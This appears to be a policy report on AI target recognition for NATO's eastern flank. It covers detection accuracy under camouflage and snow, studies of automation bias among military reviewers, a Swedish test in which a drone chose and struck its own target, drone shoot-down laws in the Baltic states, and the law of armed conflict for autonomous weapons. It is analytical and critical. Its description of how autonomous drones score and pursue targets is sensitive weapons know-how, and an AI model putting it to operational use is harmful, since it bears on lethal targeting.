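| Test photographs | Number | Score after ordinary training | Score after adding edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 69 | 75.4 | 70.9 |
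| All camouflage | 303 | 56.8 | 69.9 |

The extra training recovered less than half of the loss. It did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, because the image editor could not reproduce how it looks. This type is meant to hide a vehicle from infrared and other sensors as well as the eye. When the team trained the editor on 14 pairs of images, the score for this type rose to 79.8, but the score for all camouflage fell to 64.9. An army can adapt its software to a new disguise if it has a few good examples, but the change may make the software worse at something else.

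The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicles clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Confusing two kinds of NATO howitzer may not matter much, but the seven types included both the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2. Telling types apart would probably be harder in images taken by a drone from above and at a distance. The test set was also small, and the team tried only one detector.

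Bad weather also makes it harder for AI to identify vehicles. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several programs could identify 18 types of vehicle when digital rain, snow or solid bars hid part of the picture. Rain and snow reduced accuracy more than bars covering the same area. With about 80 per cent of the picture hidden, one program lost 60 percentage points of accuracy to rain and 22 to bars. Rain breaks up the whole image, whereas a tree hiding part of a tank leaves the rest recognisable.

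In the same study, training the last layer of one program on military photographs raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent, but its average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30 to 32 per cent. The snow averages come from multiplying the clear-picture accuracy by the study's robustness score, which fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Van Woerden and colleagues calculated that score by averaging the program's accuracy over all levels of snow, from none to complete cover, and dividing the result by its accuracy on clear pictures. The digital snow consisted of small grey dots, and the average includes levels at which nobody could see the vehicle, so accuracy in real snowfall might be higher. Still, a buyer who saw only the clear-picture score would greatly overestimate how well the program would work in a Latvian winter.

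Neither study included decoys. A program can correctly recognise the shape of a tank and still be wrong about the target if the tank is a rubber decoy.

### What armed forces have published

Military exercises are closer to real use, but the public accounts contain fewer numbers. At the US Army's Ivy Sting 2 exercise, engineers trained AI models on "hulks", the old vehicles on a firing range, so that the system would identify them as tanks and generate orders to fire. According to iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype*, the system could reliably identify single targets but not yet several at once, and people validated its results. Using hulks is a sensible way to test the connection between camera and gun, but in battle a system trained to identify wrecks as tanks would lead gunners to waste shells on them.

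TechCentral.ie's *US Air Force tests combat applications of AI* (2025) reports that operators with AI software made targeting decisions faster and with less mental effort in Experiment 3, a four-day simulated trial run by the US Air Force. These benefits are useful, but they aren't evidence that the decisions were right.

The best-known result for Maven dates from before 2025. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research on the US 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave American commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Both results measure productivity, and neither account includes a rate of wrong identifications.

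### When a third of the flagged targets are wrong

An error rate that sounds low can still produce a poor list of targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that software examines 10,000 candidates, of which 1,000 are real targets. It finds 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
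| Other objects | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,350 flagged objects, 450, or one in three, are false alarms. There are so many because the 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to nine times as many objects as the 90 per cent detection rate. If camouflage or snow cut the detection rate to 70 per cent and doubled the false-alarm rate to 10 per cent, the software would flag 1,600 objects, and 900 of them, more than half, would be false alarms. It would still classify most of the 10,000 candidates correctly.

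Someone has to find these mistakes. Suppose the software passes on 1,000 of its 1,350 flagged objects, because 1,000 is the number NATO wants from NGT, and its ranking doesn't favour correct identifications over wrong ones. About 333 of the 1,000 would then be wrong. Checking all 1,000 at two minutes each would take about 33 hours of work, which four people could nearly finish in an eight-hour shift.

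Two minutes is enough to look at a second picture and read a short report, but not to request new evidence. Without the software, though, the same four people could examine only about a tenth of the 10,000 candidates, which would include only about 100 real targets. With it, they see 667, so the software helps, provided that they can remove its 333 mistakes.

### Do people follow bad advice?

Experiments have found both automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

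Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. The experimenters then gave them advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets took part in 2025, but the public took part in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar.

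In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. These percentages are low partly because they seem to include the trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

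The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have kept their answers because they trusted their own judgement.

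The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it means that official approval can increase trust in a system whether or not the system deserves it.

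A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, studied people approving strikes. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, as given in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially where a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers, but that this difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

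The experiments found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study. Willingness to approve a strike is also different from the ability to spot a wrong target. An explanation that makes people more comfortable with good recommendations might make them more comfortable with bad ones too. Explanations would be more clearly useful if they raised approval of good recommendations and lowered approval of bad ones.

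*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes Australian experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Labels from a vision AI made no significant difference to their decisions in fairly simple situations, where people relied on what they could see for themselves. A targeting officer at a headquarters rarely has an independent view, because the only image of a depot 300 km away may be one that the software has already labelled.

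An earlier experiment gave a much more worrying result. When an AI disagreed with people's first identification of a target, they reversed their decisions about 58 per cent of the time, according to the Houston Herald. Even a basic text-only program had a strong influence. Military training alone can't explain the gap between the 58 per cent and the cadets' 8 per cent, since young civilians in the same aircraft test as the cadets followed wrong advice only 18 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds in which people could verify the answer themselves, and people who can't check have less reason to stand by their first impression.

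If reviewers in the invented example accepted wrong recommendations as often as the cadets did, about 37 of the 450 false alarms would get through. At the young civilians' rate, 82 would, and at the rate in the earlier experiment, 261. The real rate could be higher than any measured in the laboratory, because participants in the aircraft test gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer who opens a file already marked "rocket launcher" sees the machine's answer first.

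### Can a smaller staff keep the final say?

The evidence supports part of the promise by NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) that people will still make the final decision. Soldiers do not automatically approve a machine's recommendations, and they sometimes trust a machine less than they trust other people.

People also make many mistakes without AI. In the practice rounds of the aircraft test, with no time pressure, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the young civilians 52 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. An accurate program could improve on those scores, and staff who ignored it on principle would misidentify more aircraft. Tired people looking through thousands of near-identical images will miss things that a program would find. Shereshevsky also thinks AI could plausibly help armed forces tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

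But ACT also wants smaller staffs to handle more targets, which could leave less time to check each one. One person reviewing the 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift without breaks would have about 29 seconds for each. The reviewer would have formal authority to reject any recommendation, but little time to identify the bad ones.

People may already have approved AI-suggested targets in war with little checking. In a passage quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, *Black Box Warfare* says that the Israeli system Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign, and cites reports that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, reviewing 37,000 targets would take about 206 hours, compared with 1,233 hours at two minutes each. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably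 wrong, and that the results reflected the levels of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, reviewers may have had more time than critics believed, but the commander's earlier choice of confidence level becomes the problem, because even careful reviewers will miss more mistakes if the list contains more of them.

The same reader reasonably wondered whether the Israeli participants had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Another limit is that the cadets saw only ten aircraft each. An experiment like that can show how people judge a few cases when their attention is fresh, but it can't easily show how they would judge them seven hours into a shift.

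Better software may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who finds a mistake in one of every 500 recommendations has less reason to keep looking than one who finds a mistake in one of every three, and will probably start to skim.

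Shereshevsky is more concerned about volume than about bias, although he stresses that this part of his argument is theoretical. He compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If 5 per cent of the targets were wrong in both cases, mistakes would rise from 5 a year to more than 900, even with the same care taken over each file. Even when every target is legitimate, armed forces that once lacked the capacity to attack them all might now do so. He leaves open whether they would cause less destruction without AI, since a determined army might work its people harder instead.

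The claim that soldiers will approve anything a computer suggests seems too strong. But ACT's assurance is untested, because none of these experiments measured what a staff missed after it was cut and its workload doubled. ACT could do this without much difficulty by hiding known mistakes among the recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject. In the invented example, a staff doing its job should reject about one recommendation in three. If it approved 99 per cent of them, its review would be a formality, whatever authority the rules gave it. ACT could also ask reviewers to classify a sample of targets before they see the machine's answer, which would take some time but show how much they depend on it.

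### Drones, crewed aircraft and targets on the ground

The amount of checking needed depends on the consequences of a mistake. If a drone defence system mistakes a flock of birds for an attack drone over an empty marsh, the crew may waste an interceptor, or recall it, but if the system misses an armed drone, people may die. Accepting many false alarms is therefore reasonable here, as is giving a person only a few seconds to stop the shot, provided that the airspace and the ground below really are empty. The more dangerous human error may be relaxing because the screen shows no threats. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this kind of error because participants in their experiment never had to notice something the adviser had missed.

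The worst error is to mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. Suppose 50,000 light aircraft and helicopters fly through an area in a year and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a drone. That makes 50 false alarms, and if the defenders accepted 8 per cent of them, they would fire at four crewed aircraft a year. An accuracy of 99.9 per cent is not nearly good enough by itself. The defenders also need evidence that doesn't depend on the camera or microphone that raised the alarm, such as a transponder signal, a flight plan or a call to air traffic control.

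Having a person in charge does not always prevent mistakes either. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Aegis was not AI in the modern sense, but the lesson applies to newer systems. Letting either the person or the machine stop a shot would have saved the airliner, unlike a rule that the person's judgement always prevails. However, such a double veto will also let more hostile drones through.

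The software has the most opportunities to make mistakes with ground targets, because enemies hide and disguise them and civilian vehicles may look similar. Staff may also never learn that they were wrong, since nobody on their side can inspect a wreck far behind enemy lines. Without that feedback, a targeting system could repeat the same mistake for months.

Ukraine says that Russia already leaves some of these choices to machines. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the remains of this and other drones and believe they can prove that AI chooses the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. The case is poor evidence about recognition accuracy, because the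 drone may have identified the petrol station correctly and then failed to reach it. But it does show that people near a target can die even when the machine picks the intended target.

### The Swedish drone that chose its target

A Swedish test in January 2026 went further than most published trials by letting a drone choose its ground target. InternetUA reported that the small drone flew over a snowy range at Karlskoga, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. Nobody intervened during the flight. The software came from Scaleout Systems, an Uppsala company supported by NATO's start-up accelerator. The test was part of a three-day demonstration by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, not one of the NATO trials that led to FUSE.

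Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software selects and pursues a target. A small computer on the drone detects known types of vehicle in the camera's images and gives each detection a confidence value. It estimates each vehicle's distance by comparing its apparent size with the actual size of that type. It then scores the detected vehicles using weights set for the mission, and the drone pursues the one with the highest score. If the drone loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

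The temperature was −18°C, with heavy fog, which the company says "challenged our object detection models". The drone still estimated its target's position to within one or two metres, but to do so it had to combine many images and recognise the target correctly. If the software mistook a 7-metre vehicle for a 10-metre type, it would place the vehicle about 43 per cent too far away.

People had more influence on the result than the headlines suggested. They defined the mission, launched the drone and kept a pilot on standby, who never had to take over. The drone also relied on a "human-drawn map", according to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). InternetUA reports that the drone had a continuous connection throughout the exercise, although Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* presents the system as independent of continuous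 radio links. The test therefore showed that the drone could choose and attack a target without using the link, but did not show what would happen if something went wrong while the link was down.

Earlier weapons could also select their own targets. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. But an air-defence radar can be identified by its signal, and few civilian objects transmit anything similar. Mistakes are more likely when a weapon recognises a vehicle by its appearance. A small drone can now do this with a cheap onboard computer, which would make jamming its control link much less effective.

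A boundary drawn by people limits where such a drone can make a mistake, but not which object it picks inside it. This hardly matters on a closed range, but on a battlefield, who is in the area can change after launch. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes just over four minutes to cover 5 km, and in that time a bus at 60 km/h could drive more than 4 km into the area. Even operators who checked the area carefully before launch might not know who was there when the drone attacked.

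Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes another Scaleout demonstration, in which the screen showed a vehicle's type with an identification probability of 89 per cent and the drone then fired automatically. If that probability is accurate, 11 of every 100 such identifications are wrong. It may not be accurate in new conditions, since a program can give equally high probabilities when a vehicle has camouflage absent from its training data. The article also raises the concern that faster decisions leave less time to ask whether the object is a tank, an ambulance or a tractor.

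Scaleout tries to handle unfamiliar conditions by repeatedly retraining the software. Each unit trains it on images from its own drones, and the units share the resulting changes to the model without sharing the images. One battalion's experience of a new camouflage net could therefore soon help all the others. The same process could spread a mistake just as quickly if nobody checks whether the drone correctly identified the vehicles in the new training data.

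Scaleout has published no rate of false alarms or wrong identifications for the Karlskoga system, and a single successful strike isn't enough to estimate either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone picks the wrong object in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, the company would need about 300 attacks in a row without a mistake, with civilian vehicles and decoys among the objects the drone could choose.

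## Which laws and policies govern AI targeting and the shooting down of drones?

The incursions happen in peacetime, when a state that shoots down a drone over its own territory relies on its sovereignty and national laws. In war, the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) governs attacks, including the deep strikes that NGT would help staff plan. No treaty deals specifically with military AI.

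### Sovereignty over airspace

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Foreign military aircraft and pilotless aircraft need permission to enter. A drone that enters Latvia without permission therefore violates its airspace, even if it entered by accident and regardless of who launched it. Allied jets shot down one such drone near Balvi in August 2026, and Latvia did not have to establish its origin first. It turned out to be Ukrainian, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026).

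Sovereignty does not give Latvia the right to fire across the border. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force on another's territory in self-defence against an armed attack, but a single stray drone would rarely count as one. Babel reported that Latvia's army commander, General Pudāns, said he did not yet have permission to shoot drones down at the border or hit their launchers, and so could not guarantee the success that society expects. A change in Latvian law would not be enough to make strikes on launchers in Russia legal.

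If Latvia let Ukraine attack Russia through its airspace, Russia would also have a stronger legal argument that Latvia had joined the war. This helps explain why the Latvian National Armed Forces stressed on 19 May that Latvia had not opened its airspace for such strikes or allowed Ukraine to launch them from Latvian soil.

### Who may bring a drone down?

Latvia has gradually given more people the power to stop a drone:

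| Who | When they may act | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces and border guards | A potential threat | Powers that predate the recent reforms |
| Police | Illegal use of a drone, or suspicion of a crime | Amendments after the 2024 Rēzekne crash |
| Guards at critical infrastructure | A remotely controlled drone nearby that may threaten the site | Parliamentary vote of December 2025 |
| NATO fighters | An object that poses a threat | NATO command, with wider authority since July 2026 |

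Before the reforms, police could locate a drone and its pilot but had no legal power to force the drone down, according to Militarnyi's *Police authorized to shoot down drones in Latvia*. Police may now use explosives in some cases. The guards' new power to shoot down drones covers ports, airports and power facilities, among other sites, according to The Baltic Times' *Security services will have right to shoot down drones posing threat* (2025). The government also proposed to let police and border guards jam drones, which only the armed forces and national security authorities could do at the time, according to Via Baltica's *Latvia*.

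These reforms mainly suit small quadcopters. A guard with a rifle has little chance against a Shahed, which may not be "remotely controlled" if it flies a stored route. The guard also can't know whether an interceptor is already on its way unless somebody shares the track with the site.

Lithuania changed its aviation law and its statute on the use of military force in September 2025, after two Russian Gerbera drones had entered the country, one reportedly carrying explosives, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lithuanian military granted new powers against drones*. The military may now quickly use force against a drone in a restricted area if the drone breaks the army commander's flight rules, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Changes Laws to Give Military More Powers to Fight Drones*. This simplifies the decision, because an officer can establish a drone's location much faster than its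 purpose.

Romanian law allows the armed forces to destroy a drone that neither Romania nor NATO controls, according to 112.ua. Far-right parties challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, but it came into force and Romanian pilots used it in July 2026. Applying it requires good data about friendly flights, because a Romanian police drone missing from the military's display would look like an intruder.

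None of these laws requires anyone to fire. In August the Latvian defence minister, Raivis Melnis, confirmed that any drone entering Latvian airspace would be shot down, according to The Baltic Times' *Drone that entered Latvian territory on Friday came from Belarus* (2026). Three months later, a drone flew the length of the country and left. Latvia's defences could not fully carry out the policy Melnis had announced.

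### NATO's fighters

NATO commands the allied fighters over the Baltic states, which has limited what the host governments could do with them. When a Russian drone crashed near Rēzekne in 2024, the jets stayed on the ground because the situation did not meet NATO's conditions for take-off, according to The Baltic Times' *Baltic air patrol mission must be expanded after incident with Russian drone* (2024). Latvia's defence minister at the time, Andris Sprūds, wanted NATO to let the jets attack drones.

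NATO jets first shot down a drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026. Militarnyi's *French Fighter Jet Shoots Down Drone That Violated Latvian Airspace* reports that NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany sent up two Romanian F-16s, and that the drone got about 80 km into Estonia. A drone as fast as a Shahed would need about 26 minutes to fly that far. In June, French jets shot down another drone over Latvia. Melnis told reporters that NATO command made the final decision, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Insider reported that the authorities first confirmed that the shot would not endanger people or civilian infrastructure.

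At its Ankara summit in July, NATO changed its Baltic mission from air policing, a peacetime format dating from 2004, to air defence. Pilots may now destroy "objects that pose a threat", according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets over the Baltics get authority to shoot down*. They no longer need political approval to do so, according to Current Time, a Russian-language channel linked to Radio Free Europe.

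The new authority also covers crewed military aircraft, where a mistake would be far more serious. A Russian helicopter that strays over the border for 42 seconds, as one did in Poland in September, is an intruder but hardly a threat. Because commanders no longer have to ask a minister, telling an intruder from a threat depends more on NATO's rules and on how good the commanders' information is.

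### Airliners overhead and people below

States have also accepted limits on what they may do in their own airspace. In 1984, a year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, they agreed to add a rule to the Chicago Convention against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The rule was meant mainly to protect people on board, but its text does not exclude civil drones. The rule does not affect the right of self-defence.

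In May 2026, NATO's jets over Latvia could engage a target only after identifying it visually, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026). The Baltic Times' *Airspace threat in Latgale is over* reported that the Romanian pilot over Estonia identified the target visually before firing and took particular care to keep civilians safe. This rule guards against the worst error, mistaking a light aircraft for a drone, but it is hard to follow at night or in cloud. An interceptor drone with a thermal camera might let an operator make the same check without a pilot flying beside a slow target.

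The European Convention on Human Rights, which covers all the eastern-flank states, also protects people on the ground by requiring governments to plan operations so as to minimise the risk to life. Officers who hold fire over a town, as the Polish commanders did in November, therefore have a legal reason to do so. A drone can still be dangerous after it comes down, even at sea. In August, Romanian military divers blew up two Gerbera drones in the Black Sea to protect a shipping lane and the work on a gas platform, Euronews reported.

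### The rules for attacks in war

The law of armed conflict applies once states use armed force against each other. It has three main rules for attacks, and software can help with part of each:

| Rule | What the commander must decide | What software can supply | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is the target a military objective now? | Type, position, recent activity | Whether a hotel or lorry still has a military use |
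| Proportionality | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with the military advantage? | An estimate of the harm | How much the advantage is worth that day |
| Precautions | What else can the attacker feasibly do to check the target and reduce harm? | Other weapons, times and directions of attack | How much delay and risk to accept |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war, gives the most detailed recent account of how these rules apply to autonomous weapons. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank or military radar nearly always contributes by its nature. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers is a military objective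 only while the army uses it that way. When in doubt about an object that normally has a civilian purpose, the attacker must presume it is civilian.

Correct identification by a program therefore settles most of the legal question for a radar, but very little of it for a lorry.

Proportionality requires an attacker to forecast, before the attack, the harm to civilians and the "concrete and direct" military advantage. States disagree about how broadly to measure that advantage. Ten countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, consider the advantage from the attack as a whole. If an army destroys five radars to open a route for its aircraft, destroying each radar may bring more advantage as part of the plan than by itself. Software that scores each target separately would leave out this added advantage. If it instead counted every strike's contribution to winning the war, it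 could be used to justify almost any strike. The ICRC accepts the broader measure only for an attack with defined limits.

Even after an attack has been ordered, attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it if the target proves to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. In the ICRC's view, they cannot excuse a missed precaution by saying that their weapon was too fast or too autonomous to stop. If another available weapon would allow a person to intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the law may require attackers to use it.

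### Duties of states and commanders

States must respect the law and ensure that others respect it. They must train their forces, provide legal advisers and review new weapons. Commanders and anyone else who plans, decides on or carries out an attack must apply the rules to that attack. The software has no legal duties, so a commander who accepts its recommendation is still responsible for the decision.

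The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. On this view, the commander must be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. Someone who launched a drone like the one at Karlskoga towards a road would therefore have to consider that a bus might arrive later. This assessment is manageable for short missions in small areas without civilians. Other lawyers say the attack begins when the weapon selects its target, which leaves unclear who makes the legal assessment at that moment.

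Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye is a party to the Protocol. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

AI makes this duty harder to fulfil in two ways. Reviewers need to know how a system will behave, and the ICRC considers a weapon unlawful if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. States must also repeat the review when a change alters how the weapon works or what it does. If a drone maker updated its targeting software every three weeks, it would produce about 17 versions a year. A state with ten such products would face about 170 possible reviews a year, so it would need an automatic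 test to identify the updates that affect target selection.

It is less clear whether Article 36 covers NGT, which recommends targets but does not fire at them. Lawyers disagree about when a planning tool becomes a means or method of warfare. Governments would be wise to review NGT anyway, because a tool that removes 9,000 of 10,000 candidate targets has more influence over who is attacked than most missiles do.

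### Can software apply a legal threshold?

ACT's plan to build legal thresholds into its targeting system raises a long-standing dispute over whether legal definitions can be reduced to numbers. The ICRC holds that the definitions of a military objective and a combatant depend on context and values, and "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It gives the example of a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands, who may look much like one preparing to shoot. It also notes that some states treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk.

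Supporters of automated limits can reply that armed forces already use numbers, such as casualty ceilings, and that a program would apply a ceiling the same way at any hour. It would also keep a record, which helps investigators.

A ceiling on expected civilian harm differs from the legal test, which weighs that harm against the military advantage. Suppose an attack on a fuel depot is expected to harm four civilians and the ceiling is five. In the morning, an armoured brigade needs the fuel to continue its advance, so the advantage is large. By evening the brigade has withdrawn and the depot hardly matters. The program would pass the attack both times, although the same harm might be excessive in the evening. Software can safely use a ceiling to stop an attack or send it to a superior, but it should not treat an attack below the ceiling as lawful. A green symbol on the screen could easily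 give a busy officer the impression that it is.

### What binds NATO members?

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Engineers can use the principles as a checklist. For example, a system that logs which sensor supplied each fact satisfies traceability, but one that hides its confidence values does not.

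NATO's principles are political commitments that no court enforces. Members are bound by the treaties they have ratified, customary international law and their own legislation. In a NATO operation, their forces also follow rules of engagement that all the allies have approved, and each country may add its own restrictions. One ally may therefore be able to use an AI recommendation that another cannot. NATO could give its principles more force by writing them into purchase contracts, so that suppliers would not be paid if their software could not show the reasons for its rankings.

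European Union law adds little here. The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. The EU reasoned that national security remains the responsibility of its member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. Because the exemption depends on the use, the Act does not apply to a drone-recognition program when the Latvian army uses it, but may apply when the police or an airport uses the same program. The supplier would then have to check which obligations apply.

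### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Support for a new treaty grew during 2026. In one week of talks in March, the number of states that favoured negotiating from the chair's draft rose from over 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The expert group's chair told a United Nations committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

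ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft that the group was about to consider. The draft would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and would require human judgement and control as well as tests in realistic and varied conditions. The chair had dropped an earlier provision that restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC wanted both the restriction and the ban included, but still thought the text good enough to start negotiations.

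The decision fell to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November. Seven countries, only one of them a NATO member (Belgium), proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that it might fall short.

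Even a strong treaty might have little effect on most of what companies showed in Latvia. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation. This definition excludes software that only advises people, which is how ACT describes NGT. It also excludes a weapon that only locks on to a target chosen by a person, such as a Blaze interceptor whose operator decides whether to trigger the warhead. It would cover the Karlskoga drone, which chose its own target. The CCW also deals mainly with armed conflict, while the drones over Latvia arrive in peacetime.

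### How much human control?

NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) promises to leave the final judgement to people and lists "meaningful human control" among the features of responsible AI that NGT reflects. Campaigners made the phrase popular, but it is not one of NATO's six principles, and the United States' 2023 directive on autonomous weapons uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead. ACT does not define "meaningful human control". A commander who approves each target would satisfy almost any definition, but one who approves a list of 1,000 might not.

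Hart (2025) takes a much more permissive view in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published in the journal of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited institute in Germany. He writes that NATO struggled to attack 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011. He argues that a war against an enemy about as strong as NATO would require hundreds a day, and he wants more than ten times the targeting capacity without more staff. Under his proposal, political leaders would keep tight control of strategic targets, especially where attacks risk nuclear escalation. For other targets, such as artillery about to fire, he accepts "limited, and sometimes no, direct human involvement", with authority granted in advance.

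Hart is a retired British air vice-marshal with long experience of intelligence and targeting. He also advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing, and his proposed system relies heavily on cloud computing. His argument about communications is hard to dismiss, because a unit cut off from headquarters cannot ask for permission. But the unit still has people in it, so losing contact is a better reason to delegate the decision to a junior officer than to remove people altogether. His argument about speed assumes that the software identifies targets reliably, and the published tests with camouflage and snow give little support for that.

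The US Army's plans for the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative lie somewhere between these positions. Software would fly the drones, which is the work that takes the most people, and a person would make the final decision on a strike. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the initiative's data backbone, explained that "we don't have a million pilots", according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. However, a few operators responsible for thousands of drones could still become a bottleneck.

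The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons by type of target as well as by human supervision. It wants to prevent the most unacceptable uses, and tells governments that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons" (ICRC (2026)). It would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest to targeting objects such as missiles, radars and tanks in places without civilians. Its president argued for human control at the UN Security Council on 24 November, three days after the Geneva compromise (Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*).

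Hart and the ICRC could both accept a machine that selects a gun or missile launcher as its target. They differ over whether a person must supervise the machine and be able to stop it, and over what should happen if civilians may be nearby. The ICRC's rule would prevent a machine from searching for people as targets, but it would not protect soldiers in general, since the machine could still select a tank with a crew inside.

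Campaigners want stricter rules. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called for negotiations on a legal instrument to begin that year, and linked military AI more broadly to reports of serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza. The British group Article 36 (2019), named after the rule on weapon reviews, supports a ban on targeting people but warns that this alone would leave many urgent concerns unanswered. Under such a ban, a machine that targets only vehicles could still hit a bus carrying civilians.

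The usual precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. That precedent is now somewhat weaker on NATO's eastern flank, because Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty over the threat from Russia. They might be equally reluctant to give up a weapon that they expect Russia to use.

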